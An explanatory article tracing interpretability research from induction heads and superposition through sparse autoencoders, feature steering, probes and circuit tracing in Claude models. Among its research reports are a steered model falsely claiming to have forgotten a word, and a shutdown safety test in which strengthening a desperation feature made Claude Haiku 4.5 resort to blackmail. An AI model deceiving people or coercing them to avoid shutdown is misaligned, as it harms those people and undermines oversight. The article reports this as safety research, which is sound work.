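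The original account was slightly too simple. In a correction added in 2023, Olah reported a bug in the code that measured how heads combine. The corrected measurements showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which presumably helps them match longer sequences. The previous-token head remained as important as before.

In July 2025, Olah restated the theory in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), using features instead of eigenvalues. A previous-token head turns a feature X into "the previous token was X". An induction head attends where that feature matches the current token, and turns the feature Y it finds there into "say Y". This version should apply more easily to large models, where heads may match meanings as well as exact tokens. In the same month, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen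 and colleagues, 2025) described a method that uses interactions between features to explain where heads attend.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning, though many use the term only for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of this improvement in prediction, in transformers of every size.

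"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models. Some were small, with one to six layers and with or without MLPs, and others were Anthropic's ordinary language models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper measures in-context learning as a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text minus its average loss on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

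In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The one-layer models had no jump and formed no induction heads.

Individual predictions changed as the theory would suggest. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

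Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets α, and σ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. This gives a head the information that it would normally need a previous-token head to supply. If induction heads cause the jump, a one-layer model with this change should now have one, and it did. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier than before.

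The most direct test was to remove heads. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, while removing most other heads slightly increased it. Removing induction heads also greatly reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but that result is harder to interpret. An MLP may depend on two heads together or stop working properly because its input has changed, so the drop after removing a head doesn't measure that head's own contribution.

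Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads one at a time from the large models. The computation this requires grows faster than the size of the model, and they tested each removal on 10,000 examples at many points in training. For the large models they instead gave examples of induction heads that did more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words of an English sentence while the model translated it into French and German. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also copied repeated random tokens, which is how the paper defines an induction head.

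These examples make it plausible that the same heads do more abstract work in large models, but the examples were selected by the researchers and don't show how much of in-context learning such heads explain. The remaining argument, from continuity, is that large and small models have similar curves, so the mechanism is perhaps the same. The researchers rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
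|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The researchers had only about 15 saved versions of each large model, against 200 of each small one, so they couldn't time the two changes precisely. They also noted that the jump may instead be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and a large model can form many more combinations than a small one.

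The measure itself is another reason for doubt. Every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer ones to the one with 13 billion parameters, got nearly the same score. But large models learn tasks from examples in a prompt that two-layer models can't learn at all, so the score must miss much of what people usually mean by in-context learning. The researchers found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. They suggested that the same improvement is harder to achieve when the loss is already lower. That may be true, but it would also mean that models with equal scores can rely on different mechanisms.

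Other researchers have confirmed the basic mechanism more firmly than the broad claim. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described a test on two-layer models. His group replaced the attention scores of real heads with idealized ones and measured how much of each head's benefit remained. An idealized previous-token head preserved 99%. For induction heads, a simple rule preserved about 65%, and a rule that could also match two tokens in a row preserved about 75%. The remaining quarter comes from something else or from a fuzzier version of the rule. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads that fit the definition of induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models.

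*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, a 2024 workshop paper, extended the idea using an artificial task. It trained transformers on sequences in which the probability of each token depended on the token before it, and these probabilities differed between sequences. The models first guessed uniformly, then used how often each token had appeared, and then abruptly switched to using which tokens tended to follow which. The heads they formed used all earlier occurrences of the current token to estimate probabilities, instead of copying one continuation. The abrupt change supports the account of how induction heads form, but it occurred in small models on a task designed to need induction, so it is weak evidence of how much large models use these heads on ordinary text.

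Olsson and colleagues also wrote that they had seen no evidence of mesa-optimizers, a safety concern in which a trained model contains its own optimization procedure. Olah's 2023 summary of follow-up research mentions work by von Oswald and co-workers that complicates this. They showed that a repeated mechanism similar to an induction head could fit a linear model to examples in the prompt by simulating gradient descent, but this doesn't show that ordinary language models do so.

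### Why the MLP neurons resisted

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An account of attention alone leaves out even more than that in practice, because many attention heads use the MLPs' outputs or produce inputs for them. The method of multiplying weights together also cannot be carried through an MLP, since each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input.

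The group had good reasons to expect the neurons to be readable. The nonlinear function treats each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with neurons. The neurons also far outnumber the dimensions in the stream, so features should have less need to share them. Elhage and colleagues could also analyse a neuron in a one-layer model once they knew what it meant. One set of weights shows which tokens excite it directly, another which tokens excite it through each head, and a third how it changes the logits. But they could rarely work out what a neuron meant. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

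By February 2023, other researchers had also found that typical neurons in language models were polysemantic, and Olah wrote that this had come as a relief. Someone had found a neuron that promotes the word "an", but such cases were rare enough to be notable. The methods may have been part of the difficulty, since Arora and colleagues later explained a language model's choice of verb form with relatively few neurons. Those neurons could still be polysemantic, however, because a neuron can help predict one behaviour and also respond to many unrelated things in other contexts.

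### Softmax linear units

The group suspected superposition, which it had first described in InceptionV1 when the signal from a car detector spread into neurons for dogs. If neurons were hard to read because training mixed features together, a different architecture might discourage the mixing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this by replacing the function that MLP neurons apply to their inputs. Anthropic's models had used a smooth relative of the ReLU called GeLU. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

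SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If their inputs are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first neuron a factor of 0.95, so it outputs 3.8. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 1, each neuron gets a factor of 0.25 and outputs 0.25, for a total of only 1. A feature spread over several neurons therefore shrinks much more than one that uses a single neuron, so training should favour giving each feature its own neuron.

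To measure the effect, people looked at text that activated randomly chosen neurons and judged whether they could quickly find an explanation. They didn't know which kind of model each neuron came from, which helped guard against the researchers' interest in the new function doing well. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 30–40% in ordinary models to 40–60% with SoLU, depending on model size. But the test measured whether a person could think of an explanation, not whether the explanation was correct. It is easy to find a theme in a list of strong activations and miss everything else the neuron responds to.

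SoLU on its own made the models worse at predicting text. The researchers restored the performance by adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, directly after SoLU. The main drawback of this fix is that SoLU shrinks features spread over many neurons, but the normalization can enlarge them again. A model can therefore keep such features at small activations, which people miss when they look only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. *Softmax Linear Units* acknowledges that the change may make some features easier to see by hiding others more deeply. Olah later wrote that he believed many of these neurons had other features hidden in their small activations, though the neurons still seemed to show the most important ones.

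This tradeoff is bad for safety research if the hidden features include the dangerous ones. The result was also evidence for superposition, because the model performed worse when its features couldn't share neurons and recovered when they could again.

### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, approached the question from the other side. Elhage, Olah and their co-authors built networks so small that they could see exactly when superposition appears and why. The simplest has n inputs, each of which represents one feature, and squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions, m:

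h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the compressed version and x′ is the model's attempt to recover the original. W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimize

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over many random inputs. The researchers controlled two properties of the features. The importance Iᵢ is how much an error on feature i counts. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. In a real model, the importance of a feature would correspond roughly to how much it helps prediction, and most features are presumably very sparse, since few texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge or contain Korean.

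With n = 5 and m = 2, the model has five features but only two perpendicular directions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

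The arithmetic shows how this can work. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If all the directions have length 1, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose that only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Then

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The second and fifth features appear slightly present although they are not, which the researchers call interference. A bias of −0.31 lowers every number by that amount, and the ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The result is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the right feature is left, though its value is too low. The model can correct this by making all the directions about 1.2 times as long and the bias about −0.45, which gives an output of 1. But an input of 0.5 would then give 0.28, so weak features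 still come out too weak, and training has to find a compromise.

The table shows what happens when two features are present at once, using the original length and bias.

| Features present | Before the bias and ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

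When two neighbouring features are active together, the model recovers both, because the bias cancels the extra 0.31. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which is inactive. The model makes this kind of error on half of the ten possible pairs.

Whether that matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, about one in five nonzero inputs contains two or more features. At 99%, about one in fifty does. Greater sparsity makes the errors rare, but the model still benefits from storing three more features. A model without the ReLU can't remove interference, however sparse the features are, so it does best by keeping only the two most important ones. The same reasoning explains the opposite pairs at 80%, because features that point in opposite directions have an overlap of −1, which the ReLU removes without help from the bias.

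Larger toy models arranged their features in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes as well as pentagons. As the researchers varied sparsity and importance, features switched quite abruptly between being ignored, having a dimension to themselves and sharing one. This could explain why some neurons are easy to read and others are not. Superposition may also explain adversarial examples. In the last row of the table, feature 2 appears only because two other features are present, and an attacker could deliberately use this to fool the model.

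Real layers have far more dimensions. In d dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of Anthropic's small models. But if 100 features with random directions are active at once, their total interference is typically about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36, more than between neighbours in the pentagon. Real models must therefore either keep the number of active features low or arrange features better than at random.

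The toy models show that superposition can happen and that ordinary training produces it when features are sparse, but not that superposition is what makes a language model's neurons hard to interpret. The researchers supplied the features as separate, mostly independent numbers and trained the model to recover every one. Nobody gives a language model a list of features, and the features it learns are probably related to each other, so the list may not be well defined. The toy models also don't show how many features a layer of a real model contains.

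The data matter too. When the group later trained similar models on small, finite datasets, the feature directions looked messy, but the activations of the individual training examples formed neat shapes. The models had apparently memorized the examples instead of learning the features. Roe and Goldstein point out in *Alternative Models of Superposition* that other toy models are possible, although researchers have studied the original design extensively. They spent only about 30 hours on their experiments and say they are not confident in the findings.

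The theory did give the group a more definite problem. If a layer stores many sparse features in directions that overlap slightly, researchers should be able to recover those directions from its activations without retraining the model. Anthropic later attempted this with sparse autoencoders.

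## Why did learned features replace neurons as the unit of study?

Before the group at Anthropic settled on recovering features from a finished model, it tried to train models whose neurons each represented a single feature. SoLU had encouraged each feature to use its own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter attempt, in which the group trained models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

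Training a model to predict the next token can favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even without superposition. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can assign the correct token a probability of 1 in a quarter of cases and has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give them a fully readable language model, so they left the model as it was and looked for its features after training.

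### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes an activation vector x from the model under study, turns it into a list of feature activations, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild x from that list. The encoder computes the activation of each feature i, and the decoder adds up the features' directions:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

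The vector eᵢ detects the feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction in activation space, and cᵢ and b are biases. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Neither specifies which features the autoencoder should learn. λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer, smaller activations. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

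The pentagon from the toy models, with its five features in two dimensions, shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose only feature 1 is present, so the activation vector is d₁. A dictionary with all five directions can rebuild this vector exactly in infinitely many ways. One is 1 × d₁, and another is 1.62 × d₂ + 1.62 × d₅, because the sideways parts of the two neighbours cancel. The activations add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. A dictionary with only two entries could not hold all five directions and would have to describe most of the features as mixtures.

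The trick fails in the same case as the toy network did. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their sum equals 0.62 × d₂, so the sparsest description uses only feature 2, which is absent. Such coincidences should be rare when features are sparse and there are hundreds of dimensions.

Finding the sparsest description exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a sparse autoencoder only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot extract. The autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is.

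### Older and parallel work

The idea came from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that neurons in the primary visual cortex represent natural images as sparse combinations of elements from a large set. In their theory, the biological neurons are the sparse elements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) points out that interpretability researchers reverse these roles, treating artificial neurons as the data and features as the sparse elements that explain them.

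Other researchers had applied such methods to language well before Anthropic did. Several groups, including Manaal Faruqui's in 2015, found meaningful directions in word vectors, and one of them used a sparse autoencoder. Gabriel Goh, later of the Clarity team, explored related ideas in 2016. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and co-workers applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, though their dictionary had no more elements than the space had dimensions. After *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Lee Sharkey and co-workers concentrated on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group for this.

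That line of work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which came out a few weeks before Anthropic's paper. It studied two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. On average, features scored well above single coordinates of the residual stream and above directions from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Many individual scores were also modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

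### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model they could not already explain, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, and mostly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

One feature the autoencoder learned responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, including a little Arabic, so a researcher checking neurons one by one would not have found an Arabic detector. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model wrote Arabic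 script instead. The autoencoder is not given the model's output, so this is evidence that the model uses the feature and that it isn't just a pattern in the text.

They picked that example because it is easy to check. For a fairer comparison, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated 412 groups of examples from 162 features and neurons. The groups covered the whole range of activations, which avoids the weakness of the SoLU test. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater with a stake in the result.

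Features also did better than neurons in automated tests, though the difference was smaller. Claude wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then used it to judge which tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers ran two checks on whether the features reflected the model or only the text. First, they trained a second model from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. Second, they randomly shuffled the first model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

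Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 transformer paper before leaving Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. A significant fraction of the features were again interpretable. But more than half rarely activated, and almost all of these rare features had encoders pointing in the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model learns very little, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people use. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model.

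| Dictionary size | Features that never activated in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% |
| About 4 million | 35% |
| About 34 million | 65% |

The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working features. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many of the features were far more abstract than a script detector. One responds to errors in computer code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased its activation while the model was reading correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set the activation to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Other features respond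 to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest normal activation and asked the model about itself, the model described itself as the bridge. For 24 hours that month, the public could talk to a version altered this way. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

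Steering of this kind is good evidence of what a direction can do. The researchers had labelled the feature from texts that activate it, then tested the label in conversations where the feature would normally be inactive. But they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how the model uses it at ordinary strength.

The paper also lists features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. In one test, the researchers told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely replied that it had. When they raised a feature for inner conflict, or another for honesty, it replied that it had not forgotten the word. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such features alone. A model trained on many stories about betrayal needs to represent betrayal to predict them.

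### Is steering a practical tool?

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) replaced striking examples with measurements. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, and gave it multiple-choice tests. Steering within a moderate range, from −5 to 5 on their scale, did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range.

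Steering within that range changed the model's answers, but the effects were hard to predict. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from one end of the range to the other raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while the feature for immigration itself raised it by only 4%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias without lowering accuracy. In a limited comparison, changing the instructions in the prompt was about as precise as steering.

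These results weaken an inference readers might draw from the Golden Gate demonstration, that raising a feature affects its labeled subject and nothing else. Researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, which does not guarantee what raising it will do.

### GPT-4 and a return to InceptionV1

OpenAI published its own large dictionary in June 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Goh was among them. They removed the sparsity penalty because it distorts the activations it is supposed to reveal. If a feature's true activation is a, and no other feature is involved, the autoencoder chooses f to minimize

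(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates every activation by λ/2. Gao and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. They also changed how the autoencoder is initialized and added a loss term that keeps training inactive features. In the end, 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

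Researchers also applied the method to InceptionV1, the network where the work had begun. Gorton, who found the missing curve detectors, used dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as neurons in five of its early layers. One neuron that Olah's group could not classify contributed to features for colour contrast and for changes in brightness in various directions. Another, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one for fur. Gorton made pictures of the features with the 2017 feature visualization technique.

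This was a useful test because years of earlier work had established what many of the neurons respond to. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes. To save computing power, Gorton first trained dictionaries for some layers on only one branch, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But in a dictionary for the whole of layer mixed3b, features spread across branches, and even the most specialized one had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch that contains the curve detectors. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reported examples of features spread across layers.

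### How much do the dictionaries miss?

The most direct objection is that a model performs noticeably worse on the reconstructed activations than on the real ones. How much worse depends on the comparison. In the one-layer model, the main dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to prediction, and the largest preserved 94.5%, measured against a baseline with the layer's activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of baseline is far too easy for the residual stream, because zeroing the stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% by this measure. They preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when running on the reconstruction, and they found it was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed.

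The ten percent figure sounds worse than it is, because the last improvements in a language model's loss take a great deal of compute. But those improvements probably account for much of what makes a large model interesting, and a dictionary that loses them is a poor basis for claiming that a model has no dangerous knowledge.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary of features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. From chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they worked out a rough rule that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding the rest with existing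 methods would take more computing power than training the model had. Some of the missing concepts may still be present as combinations of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but searching the dictionary for such a concept by name would find nothing.

### Splitting features

A second problem is that the list of features changes with the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 entries. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responded to readable text encoded in base64.

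That discovery supports splitting, since the distinction was real and nobody had thought to look for it. But one large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics, and the penalty itself could create these. Suppose the model stores "the" and "physics" in two perpendicular directions, each with an activation of 1. With two separate features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single combined feature, pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41 to rebuild the same vector, so the autoencoder can lower the penalty by learning the combined feature, even though the model stores the two separately.

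Bricken and colleagues accept that this may happen, but they think the model also has a reason to store such combinations. With separate features, it could only add a preference for words that follow "the" to a preference for words common in physics, whereas a combined feature lets it predict the next word more precisely. They suggest that there may be an ideal set of features, which a large enough dictionary would find and smaller dictionaries summarize in less detail. On that view, the number of features matters less than it seems to, because a smaller dictionary can leave out detail without being wrong.

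The map comparison works only if the fine features are distinct. If some of the underlying quantities are continuous, like the orientation of a curve, the splitting could go on indefinitely, a possibility Bricken and colleagues also allow for. There is no agreed way to decide between these possibilities, because nobody has the correct list of features for a real model. The loss is a proxy for interpretability, and sometimes a bad one. Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty that improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they did not understand.

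### Simple probes

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda led, reported that dictionary features did worse than linear probes, a common alternative, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a single direction that a program learns from labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless requests. The probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that did not appear in the training data. A classifier built on about 20 dictionary features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt, and one built on a single feature failed even on the training data. Dictionaries trained on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

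This is the most damaging objection, because it concerns a job that safety teams need done and a method that takes almost no resources. Bricken and colleagues had hoped that features would let people monitor a network for particular concerns. But if someone already knows what to look for and has enough labelled examples, there seems to be little reason to train a dictionary first.

People often don't know in advance what to look for. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary, once trained, supplies millions of directions, including ones nobody would have thought to label. They would not have predicted that a feature for inner conflict would be active just before the model lied about forgetting a word. They also made probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain features. They could not interpret any of these probes from the texts that activated them, and most did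 not steer the model as intended. But this comparison is unfair to probes, since a probe learned from a few examples is bound to be poor. Together the two experiments suggest using dictionaries to find out what is going on and probes to detect it reliably afterwards.

### How Anthropic uses features in 2026

Anthropic now divides the work in a similar way. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes starting from a transcript in which a model behaves in a concerning way and looking for features that were active, such as ones for distress or for the suspicion that the conversation is a test. Researchers can then trace what influenced these features, or use them as probes to monitor other transcripts.

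Finding the right features is tedious because even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. Anthropic's fellows have tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn and training a dictionary on the averages. In their example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the dictionary trained on averages had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

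They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two kinds of dictionary. It preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn in 77% of cases. Using the features alone, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often capture particular phrases. Averaging seems to lose detail but keep the gist, which may be a worthwhile trade-off for someone reading many transcripts.

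The harder difficulty, which the steering study had found, is that features that look alike can affect the model's output differently. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported on two features that both respond to the word "green" and both make words for green more likely. When asked the colour of grass, the model activates both. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other does nothing, because that feature is involved in writing colours as numerical codes. The two features differ in their connections to later features.

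The researchers then assembled ten deliberately difficult groups of three to five look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the model's answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the texts that most activate each feature, which are the usual basis for labelling. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the later connections and the words each feature promotes.

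Researchers compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a safety test in which the model plays an assistant that learns it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses. Only one of the features made it resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that feature. It was also the only one connected to later features for acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

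## How are circuits traced inside Claude, and how faithful are the results?

A list of active features shows what a model represents as it reads a question, but not how those features lead to the answer. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it, largely on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

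### Replacing the MLP layers

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits because they describe the activations at one point in a network, and between two such points there are still MLP layers with neurons that respond to unrelated things. A transcoder avoids this problem because it can replace an MLP layer. It takes the same input as the layer and learns to predict the layer's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once.

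Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

The E matrices detect features and the D matrices write them out. JumpReLU gives zero for any input below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that sums tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) over the features, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the size of feature i's output weights and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty once a feature is clearly active. This should reduce the underestimation that the simpler penalty caused in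 sparse autoencoders.

Language models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers, and one cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features, compared with 3.7 when every layer had its own separate transcoder. But on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version did not show. If this reinforcement also happens in the 18-layer model the transcoders were trained on, the simpler graph is wrong about how that model works.

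### From a prompt to a graph

When the transcoder replaces every MLP, small errors in one layer become part of the next layer's input and grow. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build what they call a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the factors by which it normalizes the residual stream.
2. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction.
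3. They add whatever the prediction missed as a fixed error term, separately for each layer and token.
4. They hold the recorded attention weights and normalization factors fixed.

This model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms force it to, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

With the other nonlinear steps frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The connection from feature s to feature t is

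A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where w adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is the activation times gradient of 2018, now exact within the substitute model. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" gets 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and −0.5 from an error term. Its input is 4.5. If its threshold is 2, it is active, but without the Texas feature it would get only 1.5 and stay off.

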